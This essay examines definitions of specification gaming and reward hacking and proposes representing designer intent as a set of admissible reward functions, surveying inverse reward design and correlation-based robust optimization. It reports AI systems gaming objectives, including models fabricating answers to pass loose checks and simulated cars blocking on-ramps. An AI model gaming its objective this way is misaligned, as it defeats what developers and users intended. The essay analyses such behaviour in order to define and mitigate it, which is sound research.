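# Representing designer intent as a set of reward functions rather than one true reward

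## Gaming, the true reward and the worry about intent

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that scores well on the objective its designer wrote down but fails to do what she wanted. Many researchers call this reward hacking, especially when the objective is a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each state the system can be in, or to each pair of a state and an action. The standard definitions compare the reward function the designer wrote with a single "true" one that captures her intent. An alternative is to represent her intent as a set of reward functions, each an acceptable way of making her wishes precise, and to count behaviour as gaming when it does badly under all or most of them.

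The choice between one true reward and a set of reward functions matters because researchers now classify large numbers of model actions as gaming. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested language models in eight settings that reward cheating. In one, a file that should describe a task is empty, and the model can invent an answer that passes a loose format check. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation and the model's developers or users did not intend it. Every frontier model they tested gamed at least some of the time in most of the settings. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. A program can check whether an action scores highly, but all of these results also depend on claims about what the developers or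 users intended.

### A robot and three rooms

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the basic terms with a toy example. A household robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its reward function gives 1 for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state; here it amounts to a list of rooms to clean. The return of a policy is its expected total reward, so the policy of cleaning the attic and the kitchen has a return of 4.

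Real tasks run over many steps, and later rewards usually count for less. If γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the system is in state s₀ and takes action a₀ at the start, then s₁ and a₁, and so on, the return of policy π under reward R is

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E averages over chance, both in the environment and in the policy, and the factor (1 − γ) just makes the weights add up to one. One can also group this sum by place instead of by time. Count how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair. These frequencies are the policy's occupancy measure, μ, and the return is each pair's frequency times its reward, added up:

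J(π, R) = Σ μ(s, a) R(s, a)

The return is linear in the occupancy measure. For example, a robot that tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads earns, on average, half the attic's reward.

The proxy reward is the reward function that the designer uses in training, whether written by hand or fitted to data. Suppose the true reward gives 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy gives 1 only for the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (0), while the true reward ranks them the other way round (1 against 2). If the proxy also rewarded the bedroom and left out only the kitchen, no choice of rooms would produce such a reversal. Leaving things out of a reward function is therefore sometimes harmless, but it is not obvious in advance when.

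### Three definitions

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) informally define the term as behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the outcome the designer intended. Later papers keep citing this definition. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

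Everybody knows what those researchers wanted, so the phrase about the intended outcome causes no problem there. The phrase is harder to apply when a system finds a solution that nobody expected. Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, also surprised experts, and it was brilliant. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block and Move 37 at opposite ends of one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and they admit that they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad.

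Skalse and colleagues ask a narrower question: could a change that improves a policy by one reward function make it worse by another? They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains some π and π′ such that

J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂)

In words, some switch from π to π′ raises the return under R₁ and lowers it under R₂. The attic-only proxy and the reward of 1 per room are hackable in this sense. A theorem in the same paper shows that very few pairs are unhackable once the set includes every random policy. The definition concerns possible conflicts between two reward functions and does not yet provide a way to judge particular behaviour.

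Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that does, and they saw two obstacles. If someone trained a system on the true reward with its sign reversed, the results would be dreadful, but it would be odd to call that hacking, since nobody would have picked such a reward as a proxy. And a system that turns out merely mediocre has not obviously hacked anything, so the definition needs a threshold. They deal with both by bringing in a reference policy (their term is "base policy"), meaning the behaviour against which to measure "poor", such as ordinary human driving. Write P for the proxy and π₀ for the reference policy. Then P is an r-correlated proxy for the true reward R if

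E₀[ (P − J(π₀, P))/σ(P) × (R − J(π₀, R))/σ(R) ] = r, with r > 0

Here E₀ averages over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, and σ is the standard deviation over those same pairs. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The proxy has to go up and down with the true reward where people normally go, and may do anything it likes elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π, optimized for P, does worse by the true reward than the reference policy:

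J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the definition with a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When they optimized for speed alone, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited. The median true reward fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to about −57,380.

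### Where the true reward comes in

Each definition relies on a single correct standard, but in a different place. For Krakovna and colleagues, the standard is the intended outcome. The formula of Skalse and colleagues treats R₁ and R₂ alike, which they call counter-intuitive because they set out to study a proxy and a true reward. The assumption enters only when someone labels one of the two as the true reward. The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues depends most on the assumption. The true reward R appears in both of their formulas, so without it one cannot say which rewards are reasonable proxies or where hacking begins. They describe the true reward as unknown but do not consider that there might not be one.

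Their experiments still had to supply a true reward. In the language model experiment, a large reward model (a network that scores text, fitted to human preferences) served as the true reward, and a smaller one served as the proxy. In the other environments, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how well one could possibly do. They did not do this with language models because they had found that enough optimization could hack the "true" reward as well. They presumably judged that it had been hacked by a reader's sense that the text had gone wrong, which is a further standard that nobody had written down.

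The assumption that there is one true reward is more a habit of the field than a thesis anyone defends. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) contrasts what the designer intended (the ideal specification) with what she implemented (the design specification). *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) adopts Skalse and colleagues' distinction between proxy and true rewards and builds a small simulated world with a known gap between the two, to measure exactly how much a remedy closes it. The assumption is safe there because the experimenters stipulated the true reward.

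Hedges about the true reward are rare. One appears in a forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, which brings in the true reward only "to the extent that" one can define it well. The post also points out that the relevant intention is the developer's when training reinforces an unwanted strategy, but the user's when a finished model cheats on a task the user has just given it. "The designer" is shorthand for whichever of them has the relevant intention.

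### Why there may be no true reward

A designer may never have settled what she wants in cases she did not foresee, so there may be no single true reward that covers them. This is a deeper worry than the fact that designers make mistakes and their intentions are hard to infer, because a true reward could exist despite both problems.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic statement of the worry about intent in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The lawmakers had cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and decided that peace and quiet was worth excluding them. Then a child brings an electric toy car. Hart says that lawmakers have two handicaps, a "relative ignorance of fact" and a "relative indeterminacy of aim", and that the first leads to the second. Because they did not anticipate the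 toy car, they never decided whether to give up some quiet for the child's pleasure, so research into what they were thinking could not reveal the answer. Whoever rules on the case has to choose, and that choice makes the aim more determinate than it was before. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, cites the same two handicaps when he asks whether anyone can specify in advance, in ordinary language, how an AI system should act in truly new situations.

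It is hard to believe that any designer has a true reward function in her head, because she would already have decided every possible case, which Hart's lawmakers could not do. A rule can omit toy cars or be vague about them, but a reward function assigns a number to every state-action pair, including those no one has thought of.

Optimization makes this worse because it tends to lead to situations that nobody considered. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, but the trained cars did. Krakovna and colleagues note that the faulty assumptions behind a bad specification are often details that never occurred to the designer. Watching people doesn't fill the gap either. Gabriel (2020) observes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices that people meet in real life, which leaves out emergencies and other rare cases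 that may matter a great deal.

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, use the flying wedge in American football as an example of how people respond to an unforeseen case. Players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. The play was legal and extremely effective, but the game's authorities banned it because it was dangerous and dull and left little room for skill. Badea and Artus suggest that people may not have realized how much they valued safety, excitement and skill in the game until the wedge threatened them.

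If people had valued skill all along without noticing, a true standard existed and the wedge merely revealed it, which is no problem for the usual definitions. If the wedge led people to form a view where they had none, there was no existing standard to reveal. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes the second position on preferences in general, arguing that interaction constructs them rather than merely revealing them. On that view, an AI system that asks its designer what she wants helps create her answer.

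A defender of the true reward can reasonably reply that it is whatever the designer would say if someone showed her the case and gave her time to think. This definition works when her answer wouldn't depend on how the question reached her, which is probably true in many cases. But if her answer would depend on which example she saw first or how someone worded the question, the definition produces several true rewards and no way to choose between them.

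The worry does not extend to every case, though. Hart was equally firm that plain cases exist, since general rules would be useless without them. We can know that the ban covers buses without deciding whether it covers the toy car, and we can see that flipping the block was not what the Lego researchers wanted without a complete theory of what they did want. Intent can settle some cases even if it leaves others open, so a workable definition of gaming should give the right verdict in the plain cases without inventing an intent for the rest.

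### A set in place of the true reward

The proposal tries to do just that. Call a reward function admissible if it counts as an acceptable way of making the designer's intent precise, and call the collection of all such functions the admissible set, with or without weights on its members. Then keep the comparison that Laidlaw and colleagues make and replace their R with the set. A policy π games the proxy if it does well on the proxy and

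J(π, R) < J(π₀, R) for every R in the admissible set

or, in a weaker version, for most of them.

Suppose the robot in the three-room house has enough battery to clean either the large kitchen or both the attic and the bedroom. The reference policy is to clean the kitchen, because that is what the person who used to do the job did in the same amount of time. The designer values the attic at 1 and the bedroom at 1.5. She is sure that the kitchen matters more than either, but she has never considered whether it matters more than both together. Two reward functions are therefore admissible, one that assigns the kitchen 2 and one that assigns it 3.

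| Rooms cleaned | Return if the kitchen is worth 2 | Return if the kitchen is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen (reference policy) | 2 | 3 |
| Attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Attic and bedroom | 2.5 | 2.5 |

If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot cleans the attic and stops. This is worse than the reference policy under both admissible rewards, so we can call it gaming without knowing what the kitchen is worth. If the proxy instead gives 1 for every room, the robot cleans the attic and the bedroom and scores 2 on the proxy, while the human cleaner would have scored 1. The robot does better than the human cleaner if the kitchen is worth 2 and worse if it is worth 3. Behaviour that is poor under some admissible rewards but not others is an undecided case. A definition with one true reward would decide this case, but only because someone had already assigned the kitchen a value.

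*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) developed a precursor of this idea from population ethics rather than from gaming. Philosophers had proved that no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies all of a handful of principles that most people find compelling. Eckersley concluded that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict sense. He proposed using either a partial order, in which some outcomes cannot be compared, or a probability distribution over complete rankings. An unweighted admissible set gives a partial order, in which one policy beats another when it scores higher under every reward function in the set. Adding weights gives something very like the distribution.

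### Not knowing which reward, or there being none to know

A set of reward functions can represent two situations. On the ignorance reading, one member of the set is the true reward, but we do not know which. On the ambiguity reading, the designer's intent is compatible with every member, and no fact makes one of them the true reward.

Most technical work that uses sets of reward functions assumes that one true reward exists but is unknown. The clearest recent case is *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026). Liu, Sun and Zheng start from the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, consider every reward function that has the required correlation with the proxy, and train a policy against the worst of them. Their method resembles the proposal to represent intent as a set, but they refer throughout to a hidden true reward, and their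 guarantee assumes that it lies in the set. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) likewise refer to people's "true, unobservable objectives", and use people's preferences to correct the proxy step by step towards them.

Only the ambiguity reading addresses the worry about intent. If there may be no true reward, it does not help to say that the true reward is somewhere in the set. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) make nearly the same distinction. They separate normative uncertainty, which a system could in principle reduce by learning a reward function, from normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists to learn. They criticize research on value alignment for assuming that a precise description of human preferences already exists and only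 has to be found. Eckersley makes the point about a single person. When someone cannot say which of two outcomes is better, existing systems infer that she does not know or that the two are about equally good, but she may be torn between aims that she cannot trade off against each other.

The usual preference data does not distinguish these states. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the people who supply it generally have to pick one of two options and are not allowed to answer that the two are incomparable. Someone who is torn but has to choose therefore leaves the same record as someone with a slight preference.

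Most of the mathematics does not depend on whether there is one true reward. The theorem of Liu and colleagues gives a lower bound on how much a policy improves on the reference policy, measured by the true reward, provided that the policy stays within the state-action pairs the reference policy visits. The bound holds whichever reward in the set is taken to be the true one. The same proof therefore shows that it holds under every reward in the set at once, without supposing that any of them is the true one.

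How we should handle an undecided case does depend on whether we read it as ignorance or ambiguity. If we are ignorant of what the kitchen is worth, then the robot that cleaned the attic and the bedroom either did or did not game its proxy, and more evidence about the designer could show which. If the matter is ambiguous, more evidence will not help, and we have to wait for her or someone else to decide, as with the toy car in the park.

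The meaning of a weight also depends on the reading. On the ignorance reading, a weight of 0.7 on the kitchen being worth 3 is the probability that this is the truth, and evidence can correct it. The weight can't be that kind of probability on the ambiguity reading, because there is no single truth. It might instead record how many reasonable people would spell out the intent that way, or how naturally that version fits what the designer said. Someone has to specify which before "poor under most admissible rewards" has a definite meaning.

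## Collecting admissible rewards from the reward the designer wrote

Showing that behaviour is poor under every admissible reward requires collecting those rewards first. The designer's proxy reward is one piece of evidence about what they are. She wrote it with certain situations in mind, and it presumably suited them. Many other reward functions would have suited those situations just as well, so they are natural candidates for the set.

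Researchers have made "just as well" precise in two ways. Inverse reward design compares reward functions by the behaviour they lead to in the environment where the designer developed her proxy. A more recent method compares the rewards they assign when the agent follows the reference policy. The resulting sets differ considerably, and neither is much use for judging behaviour without outside knowledge of what the designer cares about.

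### The proxy as an observation

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats the reward function a designer writes as an observation about what she wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's running example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to encounter dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward function that makes it go to the target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She doesn't think about lava. Her reward function still assigns lava a value, as every reward function must, but she didn't choose that value, so it isn't evidence of what she wants.

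The method rests on the assumption that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, where "good" means good by the reward they really have in mind. Write π_P for the policy that the robot follows in the training environment when its reward is P. If R is what the designer wants, the probability that she writes P is

Pr(P | R) = exp(β J(π_P, R)) / Σ exp(β J(π_P′, R))

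The sum runs over every proxy P′ that she could have written, and all the returns are returns in the training environment. The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and her choice is no evidence of anything. As β grows, she becomes almost certain to pick the proxy with the best results. Bayes' rule then turns the formula round:

Pr(R | P) ∝ Pr(P | R) × Pr(R)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and Pr(R) is the prior, the probability we gave R before seeing the proxy. The result is a distribution over reward functions, which can serve as a weighted admissible set.

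The sum is hard to compute because each term requires working out what the robot would do under a different proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by either sampling a limited number of proxies or replacing the sum over proxies with one over possible routes. With the second approximation, the robot in effect works out how it would behave in the training environment under P, then infers a reward function as if it had watched an expert behave that way β times. The numbers Alice wrote therefore matter only through the behaviour they lead to in training.

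Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that one true reward exists. The likelihood formula does not depend on this assumption, because it evaluates whether it would have been sensible for the designer to write her proxy if a given candidate were what she wanted. We can therefore admit every candidate that would have made the proxy sensible, without supposing that any of them is true. The prior matters a great deal too, and it is harder to reinterpret because it is the probability that a candidate is the true reward.

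### Rewards that differ only on lava

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and the other over four cells of grass. The map has no lava. Three candidate rewards start out equally probable, and the table gives what each assigns per cell. To keep the sums simple, the return is the total reward over one run.

| Candidate | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Return, dirt route | Return, grass route | Probability after seeing the proxy |
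|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −3 | −1 | −6 | −12 | 49.5% |
| B | −1 | −3 | −100 | −6 | −12 | 49.5% |
| C | −2 | −1 | −1 | −12 | −4 | 0.9% |

Alice could have written a proxy that sends the robot over the dirt or one that sends it over the grass, and she chose the dirt. Let β be 0.5. If she wants A, the probability of that choice is e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.95. The probability is the same for B, because no training route touches lava and the lava column doesn't affect the calculation, so her choice doesn't help distinguish A from B. For C the probability is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻²), or about 0.02, which nearly rules C out.

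This holds for any β and any lava-free map, and it doesn't depend on starting with equal probabilities. If we had initially thought B nine times as likely as A, it would still be nine times as likely afterwards. All the information about lava in the distribution therefore comes from the prior.

On a new map, the short route is three cells long with lava in the middle, and a detour takes seven cells of dirt. Crossing the lava returns −3 under A and −102 under B, and the detour returns −7 under both. Training also doesn't rule out a reward D that matches A and B on dirt and grass but gives lava +98. The average value of lava across A, B and D is −1, the same as dirt, so a robot that maximizes the average return crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning on the average discards the uncertainty that the inference produced. They instead have the robot plan against the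 worst reward in a sample from the distribution, although the answer then depends on where each reward function has its zero point. In this example, the worst case is −102 for crossing and −7 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues run their experiments on a grid of this kind, which they call Lavaland. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps are 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measure the share of test runs in which the robot enters a lava cell, and compare it with the share for a robot that takes the proxy literally.

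In the easiest condition, the robot has a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. A second easy condition imitates reward hacking. The robot has two sensors that always agree in training, but in the test one reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A robot that takes the proxy reward literally heads for the lava if the proxy relies on the second sensor. Rewards that rely on either sensor fit the training environment equally well, so a robot that plans for the worst case among them goes to a target that both sensors identify. In both conditions, inverse reward design lowered the share of runs that entered lava, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the robot reliably avoids lava when it has simple indicators of terrain.

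Such indicators make the task easier than it would be in practice, because a designer who forgets lava will not build a lava detector. In the harder conditions, the robot therefore sees only 50 raw numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain. The designer intends rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, she fits a linear reward to a thousand examples of those terrains, and the results were much like those in the easy conditions. In the other, she first trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then assigns her rewards to the labels. Both robots did worse in this second version. The literal robot did so because the classifier has no label for lava and quite often labels at least one lava cell as a target. Inverse reward design did so because it considers only behaviour on terrain that the classifier has already labelled,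 which makes it harder to tell how uncertain the value of an unfamiliar cell is.

The share of runs that enter lava is an incomplete measure, since a robot that never moved would score perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their cautious robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They also list other limits. The method has to solve a planning problem during inference, which is slow in complex environments. It treats the designer's mistakes as independent, whereas real designers may repeatedly err in the same direction. It also cannot be expected to work unless the prior covers something close to the true reward. For example, if the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward on those values would represent what Alice wants.

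The robot can plan for the worst case by finding the one sampled reward that is worst for a whole route, or by picking the worst reward separately for each cell. Picking cell by cell was substantially more robust in preliminary tests, probably because a small sample then needs only one pessimistic reward for each type of terrain, rather than a single reward that is pessimistic about all of them. But the combined reward that the robot then plans against may not itself be admissible. This is acceptable for keeping a robot out of trouble, but a low score under the combined reward would not be enough to show that a policy is gaming the designer's reward.

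### Asking the designer

A single proxy mostly shows which behaviour the designer thinks is best in the training environment. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) point out that we still don't know what she thinks of everything else. In their example, Alice is tuning a program that buys flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight leg. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the $7 nonstop flight, which is the best on offer, and then stops. Because the program never wrongly chose an overnight flight while she was tuning it, she forgot to penalize them, and it later buys a cheap overnight flight that she wouldn't have wanted.

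Their remedy is to ask her to choose between reward functions. For example, she might be shown two rewards that both ignore stopovers, one that would have the program buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would have it buy an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight but prefers the second, so the program learns that avoiding an overnight leg is worth more than $2 to her. Comparisons like this can provide far more information than a single choice of the best reward function. If a designer makes no errors, her comparisons of four reward functions can reveal which of 24 possible rankings she holds, while choosing the best one has only four possible outcomes.

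The program picks the question with the largest expected gain in information, which is the program's uncertainty about the designer's answer minus the part that comes from her inconsistency. In tests on simulated flight shopping and a small navigation task, even randomly chosen small questions worked better than ordinary inverse reward design in new environments after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. However, the tests favored the method because the answers came from a program that already had a true reward function and made errors at exactly the rate the inference assumed.

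Asking Alice questions does not reveal the value of lava because, as in the worked case, she judges each reward by what it leads to on a map without lava. A and B therefore always get the same answer. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer the value of a feature missing from the training environment.

Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, addresses this by asking the questions in the environments where the robot ends up. The robot collects new environments in batches, asks the designer the same question for each environment in the batch, and plans cautiously in the meantime. In a simulation, this recovered the reward function exactly after 10 to 30 updates, depending on the size and number of batches. Questions about a single environment came close after about 50 updates but never recovered it exactly. When each batch introduced new features,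 the robot still reached the best possible performance after about 40 updates.

Liampas also tried accepting one answer for a whole batch, which would have saved the designer a lot of work, but the distribution never settled on a reward function, because a reward that gives the best behaviour in one environment can give the worst in another. He also notes that a human designer, unlike his simulated one, would not know the true reward function. If Alice has never thought about lava, she may decide her answer on the spot. The method would record that answer like any other, which does no harm when collecting admissible rewards, provided nobody later claims she had wanted it all along.

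### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

The second method needs no model of how designers choose rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that someone who writes a proxy usually imagines a range of behaviour and looks for a reward that captures her aim within it. Likewise, a reward model learned from human judgements can be accurate only for behaviour like the samples people judged, which came from some existing system.

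Liu and colleagues run this reasoning backwards. They take the proxy as given and collect every reward function that it could be a reasonable proxy for. First they rescale the proxy P so that, over the state-action pairs that the reference policy π₀ visits, it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reward function R then belongs to the set if it meets three constraints, where E₀ is again the average over those pairs:

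E₀[ R ] = M

E₀[ (R − M)² ] = V²

E₀[ P × (R − M)/V ] = r

The first two constraints fix the mean and standard deviation of R. They are only conventions, since adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies. The third constraint fixes the correlation between R and the proxy at r, which does limit how R can rank policies.

Fixing the correlation at exactly r excludes the reward the designer wrote whenever r is below 1, because the proxy's correlation with itself is 1. Liu and colleagues mention that one could instead allow a range of correlations, which would include the proxy if the range went up to 1.

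The choice of r largely determines how wide the set is. On the pairs that the reference policy visits, we can write every member as

R = M + V × ( r P + √(1 − r²) Z )

where Z is some function with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and no correlation with P. The share of the variation in R that the proxy accounts for is r². Liu and colleagues used r = 0.3 for the traffic simulator, so the proxy accounts for 9% of the variation in each admissible reward, and the other 91% can follow anything unrelated to speed. They chose that value by training policies at several values of r and keeping the one whose policy had the best worst case. That is a sensible way to tune an algorithm, but it is no evidence about what the designer meant. They also suggest estimating r from a sample of state-action pairs with known true rewards, which is no help if there is no true reward to look up.

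### Where the reference policy never goes

All three constraints are averages over the pairs that the reference policy visits. Pairs it never visits have no weight, so a reward function in the set can assign them any value. Liu and colleagues remark that the worst reward in the set can therefore be arbitrarily bad on those pairs. It also follows, though they do not say so, that the best reward in the set can be arbitrarily good there, and this matters more for a definition of gaming.

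Take any R in the set, and change its value to c on every pair that the reference policy never visits. Call the result R_c. It meets all three constraints whatever c is, so it is in the set as well. Now consider a policy π that spends a share u of its time on those pairs, with u greater than 0. Its return is

J(π, R_c) = A + u c

where A is what π earns on the remaining pairs. The reference policy never collects c, so its return stays at M. If c is greater than (M − A)/u, then π does better than the reference policy, and if c is smaller, it does worse. Both kinds of reward are in the set. Behaviour that relies on places the reference policy never goes can therefore never be poor under every member, or good under every member. It is always an undecided case.

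The argument applies even if a policy spends very little time on pairs that the reference policy never visits. Suppose M is 0, a robot spends 1% of its time in lava, and its bad behavior elsewhere gives A = −5. A reward function that assigns lava +600 brings the total to +1, so the robot scores higher than the reference policy. In the traffic simulator, one policy that Liu and colleagues tested spent about 0.04% of its time on such pairs, which is enough.

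Rarely visited pairs cause a milder version of the same problem. If the reference policy spends a millionth of its time on some pair, the limit on the standard deviation still allows that pair's reward to be up to roughly 1,000 standard deviations above or below the mean.

The set is too generous even on familiar ground, which again is not a point that Liu and colleagues make. Imagine that P is average speed and that Z measures how freely cars can join the highway from the on-ramps, and suppose that the two are unrelated in ordinary traffic. Let M = 0, V = 1 and r = 0.6. Then two members of the set are

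R₁ = 0.6 × speed + 0.8 × ramp access

R₂ = 0.6 × speed − 0.8 × ramp access

Cars that block the ramps might raise speed by 1 standard deviation and lower ramp access by 10 standard deviations. This behavior has a return of −7.4 under R₁ and +8.6 under R₂. R₂ rewards making people wait, which nobody would defend, but it has the required correlation with speed.

The example generalizes because every reward in the set built with some Z has a counterpart built with −Z. Averaging a policy's returns under the two cancels the Z terms and leaves M + V r J(π, P). A policy that games the proxy beats the reference policy on it, so J(π, P) is positive and the average is greater than M. The policy therefore beats the reference policy under at least one of the two rewards. Together with the argument about unvisited pairs, this means that no policy that beats the reference policy on the proxy is poor under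 every reward in the set. If gaming required behaviour to be poor under every reward in the correlation set as it stands, nothing would count as gaming.

This does not undermine the purpose for which Liu and colleagues built the set, because a policy trained against the worst case is affected only by the harshest rewards, however many absurdly lenient ones the set also contains. But a verdict of "poor under all" depends on the most lenient reward. A reward belongs to the set if the proxy could reasonably stand in for it, which is a much weaker test than whether the reward is an acceptable way to spell out what the designer wants.

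### Restricting rewards to known features

To make the set more realistic, Liu and colleagues also consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features:

R(s, a) = θ₁ φ₁(s, a) + θ₂ φ₂(s, a) + … with every θ at least 0

Each φ measures something people might care about, such as speed, smooth acceleration or the distance between cars, and a higher value is better. The three constraints on mean, standard deviation and correlation still apply.

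This narrows the set in two ways. First, a reward function can no longer assign an arbitrary value to an unfamiliar state, because the same weights also determine its values in ordinary states, where the constraints apply. Second, the ban on negative weights removes reward functions that penalize something good. In the traffic example, if speed and ramp access are the only features, the ban removes R₂ and leaves R₁, so blocking the ramps correctly scores poorly under every reward function in the set.

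The unrestricted set is much wider than the restricted one. In the traffic experiment, Liu and colleagues measured the return of one of their trained policies under the worst reward in each set, on a scale where the reference policy has a return of 0 and the unit is one standard deviation of the reward. The worst return was about −11,900 in the unrestricted set and +0.20 in the set restricted to the proxy's own three features, so the policy beat the reference policy under every reward in the restricted set.

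The constraints still don't limit the weight on lava if lava has its own feature and the reference policy never encounters any, because that feature is then always zero in the data and its weight appears in none of the constraints. The designer can declare that staying out of lava is good, which rules out rewards like D, but the weight can still be anything from zero upwards, and at zero the reward doesn't penalize entering lava. The formula that Liu and colleagues derive for the worst weights does not cover this case, because it requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse when a feature is always zero.

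### What each method admits

Both methods require rewards to fit the proxy in the situations the designer considered and leave them unconstrained elsewhere, but they define fit differently. In inverse reward design, a reward fits if a designer who held it would have been content with what the robot does in training when it optimizes her proxy. Because this method assumes that designers choose proxies that work in the training environment, it is a poor guide to gaming that happens during training. For example, it would treat the flipped Lego block as evidence that the researchers wanted the block flipped. The correlation set requires only that the proxy track the designer's aim during ordinary behaviour, so it allows that optimizing the proxy may go badly wrong in the same environment.

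Inverse reward design has an advantage in unfamiliar states because it uses a prior. Mindermann and colleagues, for instance, let every weight range from −9 to 9, which limits how good or bad an unknown feature can be. But the experimenters chose that limit, and a prior that treats good and bad alike still includes rewards that favor driving into lava. If the detour in the worked case is the reference policy, crossing the lava does better than the detour under A and D and worse under B. The choice should be obvious, but it is left undecided because nothing in the set reflects the common knowledge that lava destroys robots.

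The clearest sign that a set is too wide is an undecided verdict on a plain case. One can then look for the reward that makes the behaviour acceptable and ask whether any designer could have meant it, as with R₂. In a robot that plans against the worst case, the sign is inaction. Liampas's cautious robot sometimes ignored its goal and stayed near the start, where its rewards were certain, which he calls "blindness to success". He adds that a robot that gave enough weight to certainty could even choose a harmful action with a known reward over a useful one with an unknown reward.

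A set that is too narrow is harder to detect, because the conclusions drawn from it look clear. Mindermann and colleagues ran a test in which the true reward contained interactions between features but the inference considered only weighted sums of features. The resulting distribution showed little uncertainty about what the designer wanted and no sign of the error, yet the program performed badly in new environments.

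The practical check is to enlarge the set and see whether the conclusion still holds. The traffic policy that beat the reference policy under every reward built from speed, acceleration and headway failed this check. When Liu and colleagues replaced speed with commute time, which the true reward in that experiment uses, the policy's worst return fell from +0.20 to −0.12, below that of the reference policy.

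## Collecting admissible rewards from demonstrations and preferences

A designer who cannot write down what she wants may be able to show it instead, by doing the task herself or by saying which of two attempts is better. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward functions that would explain such behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, just as many fit the same written proxy, and watching the person for longer does not always narrow them down. Researchers have therefore worked out which sets of rewards fit a given kind of evidence. These sets are natural candidates for the admissible set, but most need further restrictions before they can be used to conclude that gaming has occurred.

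### The feasible reward set

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Write π_E for the policy that a person demonstrates, and J*(R) for the highest return that any policy can reach under R. The feasible reward set contains every R for which

J(π_E, R) = J*(R)

Ng and Russell treated the size of this set as a problem, which they called degeneracy. They suggested picking the reward function that best separates the demonstrated policy from other policies. More recent theory often studies the whole set.

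If the demonstration also serves as the reference policy, a policy is gaming only if it does worse than the demonstration under every reward in the set. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that every policy is optimal for the reward function that is zero everywhere. The set therefore always includes that function, and because all policies tie under it, no policy can count as gaming.

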